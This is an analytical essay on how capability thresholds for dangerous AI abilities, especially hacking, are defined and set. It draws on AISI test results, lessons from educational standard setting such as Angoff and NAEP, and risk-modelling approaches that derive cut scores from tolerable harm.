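Some levels only place a model relative to other models. For example, AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run), were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A government can use this gap to estimate how soon an ability now available only through a company will be available to everyone. The gap doesn't show whether that ability is dangerous, since two harmless models could also be six months apart.

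Relative levels change even when the model doesn't. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, Sol had overtaken it. Similarly, if a new model solves 80% of the expert-level tasks, Model M will no longer be state of the art, although it will still solve 60% of them. A rule that requires extra protections only for state-of-the-art models would then stop applying to M.

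Companies also use other models as a baseline for risk. They ask about a new model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to existing risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some developers compare a new model with people or an earlier state of the world, while others compare it with their own previous model or competitors' models.

The last two comparisons can make rising risk look normal. If a company releases any model that raises the risk by no more than 20% over its predecessor, six releases could each pass the company's test and together roughly triple the risk (1.2<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this to boiling a frog. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that most companies' safety frameworks compare new models with existing AI, and warns that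 this could gradually normalize intolerable risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is particularly critical of comparing each open-weight release with the one before.

These comparisons make some sense, because keeping M from criminals achieves little if they can already download a model as good. But this argument works only for models that are already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers what would happen if companies also counted the models they expected from competitors. Each company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expected the others to.

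A company can avoid the gradual drift by also using a fixed baseline. OpenAI does this in biology and chemistry, where its High level compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Companies would do better to publish both comparisons, because the one with today's models shows how much difference a single release makes, while the one with a fixed year shows how much the risk has grown in total.

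### A described task

Some levels simply state what a model can do. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity partly does this, because it describes attacks a model must be able to carry out. These levels need the least interpretation because the reader doesn't have to work out what "expert" or "state of the art" means, though the reader still has to know the test conditions.

AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32-step attack on a simulated network. The network had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So when Mythos Preview completed the attack, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI said it couldn't be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

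The latest results have caveats too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching when GPT-6.2 Astra made its 12 successful attempts on Zero Energy, AISI's better-protected network, and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The model also ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so the public might not be able to do the same with the released version. The result is still impressive. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, which affects how many people could afford such an attack.

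Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. Mythos Preview couldn't complete another AISI simulation, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came first, so the test showed little about how well it could attack the equipment itself.

A level based on completing a whole task also hides partial progress. On average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps in AISI's attack, and Mythos Preview completed 22. If the level required the full attack, Opus 4.6 would get the same label as a model that couldn't complete the first step. This matters for forecasting because the successor to a model that can do half an attack may be able to do all of it.

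A conclusion about a narrower task is more certain but covers less. We know that Model M can take over one undefended network, but we would need more tests, on networks with different software and layouts, before saying that it can take over undefended networks in general.

### Harm in the world

A harm-based level describes what a model would newly enable a malicious person to do. Jackson and colleagues collected the cybersecurity levels that companies were using in January 2026, several of which were harm-based. One of Amazon's levels applied to a model that would let a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Magic, which develops coding AI, had a level for models that cut an expert's cost of finding new flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten.

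These definitions specify an attacker, an act and an amount of help, and the amount is usually the vaguest. Jackson and colleagues criticize words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", which companies rarely define. They also note that some companies promise to act on "sufficient uplift" without saying what they are comparing it with. Magic's factor of ten is clearer, but the company can apply it only if it knows what such attacks cost without AI.

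Harm-based levels need the most evidence because a test of the model measures only part of what determines harm. In the Model M trial, for example, the model raised beginners' success at breaking into a practice server from 10% to 30%. To conclude that M would cause harm, we would also need to know whether real targets are as easy to break into, whether the intruders could do damage once inside, how many people would try, and whether M's safeguards would stop them.

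Answering such questions takes evidence from outside AI testing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how likely an attack would be if nobody used language models. It draws on past rates of attack, case studies and incident reports, and has a specialist review each scenario. It then estimates what AI adds.

Human uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who don't, are the closest that capability evaluation comes to measuring harm. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that odds ratio would imply a success rate of 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high, not 4.7.

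This is strong evidence that AI helped with the writing, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the instructions. AISI also reports that beginners with access to AI succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding could partly reflect motivation, since keener people may both use the model more and work harder. AISI cautions that results from controlled tests may not carry over to the real world.

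### Mistaking one kind of level for another

People often read a level with one reference point as if it had another. An "expert-level" model isn't necessarily dangerous, although the two ideas are especially easy to confuse. The model can be at the expert level in a subject where expertise does little harm, and even in hacking it may add little if attackers already have an equally good model. "State of the art" is no better a sign of danger, because some model always holds that position, however weak or strong the field is.

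A model below the expert level can still be dangerous. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to steal data from organizations and demand money for it. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, broke into company networks and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal attacked 17 organizations in a month. That year, the best models AISI tested completed only about half of its apprentice-level tasks.

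## Are the boundaries arbitrary?

Choosing a reference point doesn't determine where the boundaries go. An evaluator who measures models against human experts still has to decide whether a model reaches the expert level by completing 40%, 50% or 60% of the expert-level tasks. Critics can fairly ask why the evaluator chose one number over another, and they may call the boundary arbitrary. How serious this complaint is depends on what they mean by "arbitrary".

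### What "arbitrary" can mean

A boundary may be arbitrary because it could reasonably have been somewhere else. Many legal boundaries are movable in this sense. A country that lets people vote at 18 could have chosen 17 or 19, though it had good reasons not to choose 5 or 50.

A boundary is unexplained if the people who set it gave no reason for it. OpenAI's persuasion thresholds for GPT-4o are close to unexplained, because the text of the system card doesn't give their values.

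A boundary is capricious if someone set it on a whim. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, recalls a testing specialist who always required students to get two-thirds of the questions right because he thought of himself as fairly liberal. Another preferred 90% and seemed proud of being strict. Neither had considered how hard the questions would be.

A boundary that could be moved can still have a reason behind it. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) grade how well developers have engineered AI agents for safety and reliability. Agents get from 0 to 7 stripes, one for every 12.5 points out of 100. They describe this width as a convention, 100 divided by 8. This reason is weak because it doesn't connect any particular score to how an agent behaves. They also acknowledge that they haven't yet calibrated the model's settings.

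Some boundaries are set for reasons that have little to do with ability. Shepard's 1980 review, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, recounts the case of a teacher certification exam in Georgia. Officials set a low pass mark, then lowered it further to allow for measurement error. Too few teachers passed to fill the state's vacancies, so the officials replaced the pass mark with one that produced enough teachers. An AI company could similarly choose a boundary after seeing a new model's results so that it could release the model.

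### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic about capability levels might argue as follows:

1. Ability is continuous, so two models can differ by any amount, however small.
2. No point on this continuum is special.
3. Every boundary is therefore arbitrary.
4. Labels that depend on boundaries therefore shouldn't guide decisions.

The sceptic's argument shifts between two meanings of "arbitrary". If ability is continuous and has no special points, the boundaries are arbitrary in the sense that they could be moved. A movable boundary can still be a good guide to decisions, as the voting age is. Labels would be a bad guide if the boundaries were arbitrary in the sense of capricious, but to show that, the sceptic would need evidence about how people chose the boundaries, not just the continuity of ability.

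Shepard points out that a good test can validly separate people well above a cut score from those well below it, but that people just above and just below it are almost indistinguishable. Likewise, a good benchmark can separate a model that solves 90 tasks from one that solves 20, but it can barely distinguish one that solves 60 from one that solves 59.

The sorites paradox shows why a distinction can be meaningful without an exact boundary. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it appears that a million grains aren't a heap either. The same argument applies to models. A model that solves none of 100 hacking tasks isn't capable at hacking, and solving one more task never seems to make the difference, so a model that solves all 100 isn't capable either, which is absurd.

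Some philosophers think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, although nobody can know it. Supervaluationists instead think that a vague statement is true if it holds on every reasonable way of making its words precise. On their view, a model that solves 95 tasks is capable because it falls above every reasonable boundary. For a model that solves 58, there may be no right answer. This view is more useful to evaluators because they can try several reasonable boundaries and see which labels stay the same.

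The premise that ability is continuous is mostly right. Shepard thinks all-or-nothing mastery is plausible only in tiny areas such as single-digit addition. On AISI's 32-step attack, several models succeeded in only some of their attempts. Other AI results look all-or-nothing, such as the gap between Sol and the Astra models on AISI's Zero Energy network, but a sharp gap on one test may only mean that nobody has tested the models that would score in between.

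### Natural breaks

It is harder to say whether any point on the continuum is special. Glass accepted that a boundary would make sense at a score beyond which doing better on the test brought no further benefit in life or later study, but he thought such scores would be rare. Colleagues had given him two possible examples. Training could bring children aged six to eight to about 70% accuracy in single-digit addition but no further, and telephone operators never got above 98% however much they practised. Glass doubted that these figures had clear implications for setting standards. They are limits on what people can learn and don't show that 70% is enough for any purpose.

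A better candidate for a non-arbitrary boundary in AI is the point at which a model can finish a whole chain of tasks unaided. If a model completes 31 steps of a 32-step attack, the attacker still needs the skill to do the remaining one, whereas a model that completes all 32 could let someone without any of the skills carry out the attack. Gaining the ability to do the last step may therefore matter more than any earlier gain, because it can greatly increase the number of people able to attack.

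Whole-chain success also rises steeply once a model becomes reliable at single steps. If the steps are independent and the model can't retry, its chance of finishing *n* steps is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *q* is its success rate on each one. For 32 steps:

| Success rate on each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

The rise is steep but continuous, so it supports a boundary somewhere in this region but not at a particular number. Where the region falls also depends on the test. With a chain of ten steps, it would fall at a lower success rate per step, and a higher token limit might let a weaker model finish. Even so, whether a model can complete the attack without a skilled person is a much better basis for a boundary than dividing a scale into equal parts.

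Gaps between the scores of today's models are weaker evidence of a natural break, because new models may fill them. Even if every current model scores below 30 or above 70, making 50 look like an obvious boundary, the next model may score 50.

### Gene Glass and his critics

Specialists in educational testing had a very similar argument in the 1970s, when some US states began requiring "minimal competence" for high school graduation. In a 1978 journal essay, Glass examined six ways of choosing a pass mark and concluded that each was either openly arbitrary or relied on arbitrary assumptions.

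Glass's best evidence was an experiment by Andrew and Hecht in which eight judges set a pass mark for a 180-question professional exam in two ways. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a barely competent person could rule out and assume that the person guesses among the rest. In Ebel's method, they sort the questions by difficulty and relevance and estimate how many of each kind the person would get right. The pass mark was 46% with Nedelsky's method and 69% with Ebel's. Glass estimated that 63% of candidates would pass with the lower mark and only 7% with the higher one. His estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve centred on 50%, but the pass marks are so far apart that other plausible curves would also give a large gap in pass rates.

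Glass also doubted that minimal competence exists. He argued that whatever minimum typing speed we set for secretaries, we could find slower typists who keep their jobs. He compared minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose", which toxicologists dropped in the 1920s because no single dose is just enough to kill every animal of a species. They replaced it with the dose that kills half the animals, which resembles METR's 50% time horizon.

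James Popham, another testing specialist, replied that standards depend on judgement but needn't be capricious. Shepard recounts that Popham and others also argued that flawed standards are better than none. If a school has to decide who graduates, a decent test should lead to better decisions than no test, even if its pass mark could be moved. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) similarly argue in *Setting Performance Standards* that decisions create categories whether or not anyone writes down a boundary, since some students graduate and others don't.

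Shepard accepts this reply only if there is evidence that people would make pass-or-fail decisions anyway and that the benefits of the standard outweigh the harm from wrong classifications. She thinks pass marks may be unavoidable for certifying individuals but are often unnecessary for judging a school or a teaching programme, where average scores and other summaries are more informative. This distinction works well for AI too. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a boundary, but a researcher who wants to know how fast models are improving doesn't need one and loses information by using it.

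Different methods give different pass marks, and this disagreement is harder to explain away. Ronald Hambleton argued that it arises because the methods define mastery differently. Shepard replied that if so, their results shouldn't all be called "mastery", because a school board can't see the difference. Her objection applies equally to "High" and "critical", which different AI companies use to mean quite different things.

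Glass's own solution was to judge scores by how they change. He thought we can tell whether a reading score is better than last year's, even though we may not know whether it is good. He acknowledged that this only postpones the problem, since someone must still decide how much change is enough. The approach works even less well for dangerous capabilities, because new models are usually better than old ones and almost every release would show an improvement.

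### How test makers choose a cut score

Test makers have developed formal procedures, known as standard setting, to make these judgements careful and open to inspection. A panel normally recommends a cut score, and the body responsible for the test decides whether to adopt it. According to Cizek and colleagues, specialists now widely accept that the panel is translating a policy, usually a written description of each level, into a number, rather than looking for a true boundary that already exists.

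In 1971 William Angoff described what became the most widely used method based on judging individual questions. Cizek (1996), in *Setting Passing Scores*, describes how it usually works today:

1. The organizers choose judges who know the subject and the people taking the test.
2. The judges agree on what a candidate who only just belongs in the level would be like.
3. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that this borderline candidate would answer correctly.
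4. The judges see one another's estimates, and often how real candidates did, and revise their own.
5. The organizers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the cut score.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the last step as *C* = Σ *p̄*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *p̄*<sub>*i*</sub> is the judges' average estimate for question *i*.

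Suppose the judges think a barely Capable model would solve four hacking tasks with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. These add up to a cut score of 2, so a model needs to solve 2 of the 4 tasks to be Capable. If a second panel of the same size joins and its average estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 2.6, the combined cut score is 2.3. No model can solve 2.3 tasks, so the organizers would probably round up to 3, and a model that solved 2 would go from Capable to Limited.

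Real judges disagree about where to set a cut score. Cizek gives the ratings of 13 judges for a ten-question test. In the first round, their cut scores ranged from 57% to 82%. After they saw one another's ratings, the range narrowed to between 63% and 79%, with an average of 73.8%, which meant test-takers needed 8 of the 10 questions right. The most lenient judge's second-round score would have required 7.

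Some newer methods are meant to make the judges' task easier. In the bookmark method, which Lewis, Mitzel and Green presented in 1996, the organizers first use real results to order the questions by difficulty. Each judge starts with the easiest and places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would not be likely to get right, where "likely" usually means at least a two-thirds chance. The organizers convert the bookmark's position into a cut score, the ability at which a candidate would have a two-thirds chance of getting that question right. They then take the median or average across judges, often after discussion and a second round.

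With the four hacking tasks above, a judge who agreed with the first panel's estimates would put the bookmark at the second task, because 0.6 is less than two-thirds. If "likely" meant 50%, the bookmark would move to the third task. The cut score would stay the same only if the judge moved the bookmark by exactly the right amount. The method also needs an order of difficulty that holds for every candidate, and models may not share one. For example, GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones in Irregular's results.

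The contrasting-groups method starts with real candidates instead of an imaginary one. People who know the candidates sort them into competent and not competent, without using the test. The organizers then look for the score that best separates the two groups. With many candidates, they can plot a curve of each group's scores and put the cut score where the curves cross.

Suppose experts watch eight models attack realistic networks and judge which are capable. The models then take a separate test:

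| Experts' judgement | Test scores |
|---|---|
| Not capable | 20, 30, 35, 55 |
| Capable | 45, 60, 70, 80 |

Cut scores of 40 and 58 each mislabel one model. A cut score of 40 labels the model that scored 55 Capable when it isn't, and a cut score of 58 labels the model that scored 45 Limited when it is capable. The better cut score can't be chosen from the data alone, because the choice depends on whether it is worse to miss a capable model or to restrict one that isn't.

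The cut score also depends on how the experts sort the candidates. Shepard notes that it goes up if strict judges put every doubtful candidate in the "not competent" group. She also describes an 11th-grade mathematics test in New Jersey on which the two groups overlapped so much that the statistically chosen cut score passed everyone. In AI evaluation, only a few models are close to any given boundary, and experts may know little about them apart from their test results. If they use those results to sort the models, the cut score only reflects what they already believed.

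### Picturing a barely capable model

The Angoff method depends on judges being able to picture a borderline candidate, which is difficult even when the candidates are people. In 1993 a report for the National Academy of Education suggested that judges may be unable to form such a picture or keep to it, and called the method "fundamentally flawed". Three years later, Cizek noted that researchers had done little to test these ideas, and he expected the method to remain in wide use.

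An AI evaluator has seen few models near any boundary, whereas teachers have at least met many students who only just passed. The best models also change within months, and the evaluator has to imagine how a borderline model is set up, including its tools and token limit.

The biggest difficulty is that models' strengths are very different from people's. The estimates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 rest on the assumption that a barely capable model finds the same tasks hard as a person does. But one model might solve the two easiest tasks and another the two hardest. Both would reach the cut score of 2, though they might be useful to different attackers.

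Judges may do better if they picture the work rather than the model. They could start with the minimum that a Capable model must be able to do, such as taking over a small company network without help, and decide which tasks in the test are necessary for it. They could also read full records of what real models did near the proposed boundary. Cizek mentions that the contrasting-groups method has a similar advantage, because judges assess the performance of real candidates. Both changes would still require judgement, but it would be based on things judges can see.

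### "Basic", "Proficient" and "Advanced"

These ideas have been tested longest in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which assesses samples of US students in mathematics, reading and other subjects. NAEP has reported average scores on a scale from 0 to 500 since 1983. In 1990 its governing board added three levels, Basic, Proficient and Advanced, to make the results understandable to the public and to show what students should know. Panels of judges worked on the cut scores in 1992, using a version of the Angoff method.

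The National Academy of Education directed its criticism at this exercise, but the board went ahead. In 1994 Congress limited the levels to "trial" status until an evaluation found them reasonable, reliable, valid and informative to the public. They still had that status when the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) appeared.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, thought well of the procedure. The board had chosen judges with a wide range of views, given them written descriptions of the levels and documented its work, so the boundaries were not capricious. But the judges' cut scores varied considerably, and further rounds of discussion didn't consistently bring them closer together. The cut scores also varied with the format and difficulty of the questions. The board published results before resolving these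 issues.

After the judges had set the cut scores, the board revised the descriptions of the levels, so the final descriptions weren't the ones the judges had used. In later years it revised some descriptions again but mostly left the cut scores alone. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by rewriting its definition of a level but keeping the same cut score on the same test. The score may then no longer match the definition.

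The levels did agree fairly well with outside evidence, in that the percentage of students who reached Advanced was generally consistent with the percentage who did well on international tests. But the National Academies found little evidence to support the ways people actually used the levels, and many people drew the wrong conclusions from them. Reaching Higher NH (2018) reports a warning from Tom Loveless, an education researcher, that "Proficient" doesn't mean a student is working at grade level, which is a common misreading. The board has since renamed the levels "NAEP Basic", "NAEP Proficient" and "NAEP Advanced" to try to make them clearer, according to NAESP's *National Assessment Governing Board Updates NAEP Achievement Levels*.

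Even so, the National Academies advised against setting new cut scores immediately, because new ones would have made it impossible to follow the trend since 1992 and people had grown used to the old ones. They recommended first bringing the descriptions into line with the existing cut scores. This seems sensible, since a boundary that could have been set elsewhere becomes more useful the longer it stays fixed. Familiarity doesn't show that the original cut scores were right, though, and AI companies have changed their scales too often for them to have become familiar yet.

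### Moving the boundary

If a boundary could reasonably have been elsewhere, evaluators can check how much its exact position matters. They choose a range of reasonable boundaries, preferably before seeing the results, and work out every model's label at each one. They then report which labels change. Here is how this works for five models on a 100-task test with an official cut score of 60:

| Tasks solved | Cut score 55 | Cut score 60 | Cut score 65 |
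|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| 48 | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| 58 | Capable | Limited | Limited |
| 62 | Capable | Capable | Limited |
| 81 | Capable | Capable | Capable |

Two of the five labels depend on the choice between these cut scores. A report should identify those two and give the scores so that readers can judge for themselves. It should also allow for sampling error, because a model that solved 62 tasks might solve 57 of a similar set.

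In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether moving a tier's boundaries changes which models fall in it, using a scale that grades whether a model's confidence in its answers is informative. He gave 20 models 524 questions and, after most answers, let them keep or withdraw the answer. A model was "invalid" if, for example, it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers or withdrew at least half of its right ones. Four models were invalid, and the same four remained invalid when he varied the 95% boundary from 93% to 97% and the boundaries at 50% from 40% to 60%.

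This is reassuring, but the result depends on the range tested. One of the four, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, was invalid only because it kept 97.4% of its wrong answers. If Cacioli had extended the range to 98%, the model would have left the tier. Evaluators can choose the range less arbitrarily by using the spread of the judges' own cut scores. For the 13 judges in Cizek's example, that would mean testing every cut score from 63% to 79%.

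A stable boundary can also be in the wrong place. Cacioli tested his tiers on artificial patterns of answers, including one that kept 80% of answers at random. It passed as valid even though its choices were unrelated to which answers were right. He notes that separately testing whether a model's choices match its right and wrong answers can identify such cases.

To test how stable the levels are, evaluators should vary their other choices as well as the cut score. AgentStripes combines a score with minimum requirements, such as basic safety measures, that can hold an agent at a lower level than its score would earn. Naik and colleagues applied it to 30 public software projects. When they varied settings such as the weights and the width of a stripe together, the number of stripes earned by score typically changed for 9 projects. The final level changed for at most one, because the minimum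 requirements usually decided it. But changing a single safety threshold altered the final level of 13 projects, which a test of the scoring weights alone would have missed.

Missing evidence can make it unclear which side of a boundary a score falls on. Naik and colleagues couldn't assess every feature of every project, so they calculated the lowest and highest score each could have. The median gap was 6 points. A project that could score anywhere from 48 to 52, for example, would earn three stripes by score at 48 and four at 52, because there is a boundary at 50. With a boundary every 12.5 points, a 6-point range placed at random would include one about 48% of the time. Reporting "three or four stripes" would be more accurate in such cases, and Naik and colleagues do give a range when they can't determine the final level.

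Small differences in quality can also decide a label. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*, Yasuno (2026) trained an AI model to describe damage in photographs of Japanese bridges. On a set of test images, a version trained on 3,000 images scored 0.691 for similarity in meaning, and one trained on 4,000 scored 0.674. A boundary at 0.68 would give the two versions different labels, but one at 0.65 or 0.70 would not. Yasuno also notes that when human inspectors grade bridge damage from a to e, their grades vary significantly from one engineer to another.

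It is best to test a new boundary on known cases before adopting it. Glass describes a Florida school district that in 1975 stopped defining intellectual disability as an IQ below 75 and instead required a child to fall below several cut-offs at once. Far fewer children met the new definition, so when term began, many moved into ordinary classes whose teachers had no training or materials for them. After a chaotic month, the district went back to the old definition. It could have foreseen the problem by applying the new definition to its existing records. An AI company can likewise apply a proposed boundary to the results of models it has already released.

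## Deriving a boundary from acceptable risk

Standard setting can't show that the written description of a level was the right one. The strongest answer to the charge that boundaries are arbitrary is to derive them from harm. Someone decides how much harm is tolerable, analysts work out how capable a model would have to be to cause more than that, and that capability becomes the boundary.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use them. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

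Koessler and colleagues propose setting capability thresholds in three steps. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the ways a capability could lead to harm and estimates how likely each one is. Finally, they use the risk model to find the capabilities at which risk would exceed the risk threshold, and these become the capability thresholds. Companies test their models against the capability thresholds because abilities are much easier to measure than risk. This approach also puts different dangers on one scale. A company that sets its hacking and biology thresholds separately may accept far more risk in one than in the other without noticing.

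### A worked example

Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks of a certain kind each year, 1% of them succeed, and each success does $100 million of damage. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such years, is

100 × 0.01 × $100 million = $100 million a year.

Suppose also that a government would tolerate an increase of $50 million a year because of AI. A model may then raise expected harm to $150 million, which happens when the success rate reaches 1.5%. In general, the permitted rise in the success rate is the tolerated increase in harm divided by the number of attempts times the damage per success. It depends heavily on the number of attempts:

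| Attempts a year | Harm without the model | Permitted rise in success rate | Highest permitted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $30 million | 1.67 percentage points | 2.67% |
| 100 | $100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5% |
| 300 | $300 million | 0.17 points | 1.17% |

With 300 attempts instead of 100, the permitted rise shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.17 percentage points, even though the model and the government's tolerance are the same. A boundary derived this way should therefore move when criminals' behaviour changes.

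The table assumes that criminals make the same number of attempts with or without the model. If cheap AI help raises the number of attempts from 100 to 300, expected harm triples to $300 million even if the success rate stays at 1%. That $200 million increase is four times the tolerated amount, but a threshold based only on the success rate would not account for it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the limit as an absolute increase in harm, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the government in the example had tolerated "50% more harm", the highest permitted success rate would be 1.5% in every row, and the extra damage permitted in the last row would be $150 million. The government also has to say whether the limit applies to each AI company or to all of them combined, because if five companies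 may each add $50 million of damage, the total could reach $250 million.

The $50 million limit is still a choice. A limit of $40 million or $60 million would also be reasonable, and would set the highest acceptable success rate at 1.4% or 1.6%. But it is much easier to argue sensibly about how much damage to accept in return for the benefits of AI than about whether a model becomes dangerous at 55 solved tasks or 60.

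### From attack success to a test score

A company can't observe how often criminals succeed with a model it hasn't released, so it has to predict this from test scores. That prediction is the weakest step in deriving the boundary. Suppose one expert thinks that every 10 points on a 100-point hacking test add 0.5 percentage points to criminals' success rate, while another thinks they add 0.05. If the permitted rise is 0.5 percentage points, the first expert would put the boundary at a score of 10 and the second at 100.

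Real experts have disagreed by about as much. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study by SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. The study used five of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each challenge, cybersecurity experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware to attack a large company. The organizers gave them a figure of 25% for a group without AI.

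The experts' estimates implied a chance of 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The second range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than a puzzle and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

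For a task that had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes, Group A's final estimates ranged from 35% to 45% and Group B's from 27% to 28%. The increases over the 25% baseline therefore ranged from 2 to 20 percentage points.

In the worked example, the success rate of an attack could rise by half, from 1% to 1.5%, before exceeding the acceptable limit. If AI helped only with the malware, the chance of success at that step could also rise by half, from 25% to 37.5%. Group A's average estimate of 41.5% would put a model that solves the 42-minute task over that limit, while every estimate in Group B would put it well below. The two groups would give the same model opposite labels even if they agreed on how much harm to tolerate.

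Harder tasks didn't always get higher risk estimates, either. Two of the three Group A members who also rated a two-hour task gave it a lower estimate than the 42-minute one. One explained that the longer task was more tedious but needed less creativity. These estimates are strictly inconsistent, since a model that can solve the harder task was supposed to be able to solve the easier one. But they are a good reason to doubt that a higher total score always means more help for criminals.

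Only seven experts in the study answered every question, and the organizers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The study allotted only 15 minutes to each task. A larger panel would give a more reliable average, but it wouldn't settle whether puzzles predict real attacks. For that, Murray and colleagues recommend tests that resemble real attacks more closely, such as human uplift studies.

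### Attempts to model the whole chain

SaferAI followed the pilot with a much larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which built risk models for nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine experts estimated how AI would change these factors for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. They gave estimates twice, with a discussion in between. A language model simulating five different experts also produced estimates for all nine kinds of attack. In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI of the time increased the expected damage.

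The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of the other three factors were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the factors are multiplied together, estimates 70% lower on all three would make the total about 37 times smaller. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

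The experts' average total was also higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few enormous losses pulled it up. A limit on expected harm may therefore depend mostly on rare disasters, about which there is the least evidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about this work, SaferAI called the work's reliance on only two benchmarks "probably the main limitation". Some experts had complained that the test tasks had little to do with the attack steps they were supposed to estimate.

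SaferAI's calculations use a Bayesian network, a tool that Jackson and colleagues also recommended in January 2026 for setting AI thresholds. This is a diagram in which arrows connect variables that affect one another. Each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for others. Jackson and colleagues give the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or break into a system. An AI's skill with language and a company's email filter both affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The inputs could include capability evaluations, crime statistics and expert opinion.

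Jackson and colleagues cite one experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in automated, personalized phishing emails, compared with 12% for traditional phishing emails. They also cite a test in which an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails. Suppose a company's filter blocks 90% of malicious emails, however they were written. Then 1.2% of the traditional emails sent to its staff lead to a click, and 5.4% of the AI-written ones. If the company installs a filter that blocks 97.25%, the rate for AI-written emails falls to about 1.5%. The same writing ability therefore more than quadruples the company's risk if it keeps the old filter, but leaves it with only about a quarter more risk than it had before AI if it upgrades.

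This is an advantage over looking at capability alone, but the network can't supply its own input probabilities. Jackson and colleagues report no risk estimate or numerical threshold for phishing, and they acknowledge that there is still no standard way to turn evaluation results into probabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier report from the same research centre, also gives no numerical threshold. It recommends combining likelihood and severity, but its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is reached when a model is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the scientific literature. It defines "substantial" only as more than detectable.

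Another approach is to ask experts about a described ability instead of a test score. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is about malicious programs that spread by themselves. In 2025, GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits. Their median estimate of annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This question is easier to answer than one about puzzles, but a company would still have to find out whether its model gives a quarter of such attackers that ability.

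Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive a boundary that every company could share. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and then estimated how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add. They calculated that a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would add roughly $67 billion a year. Their figures for how much AI helps attackers and how well access limits work are their own assumptions.

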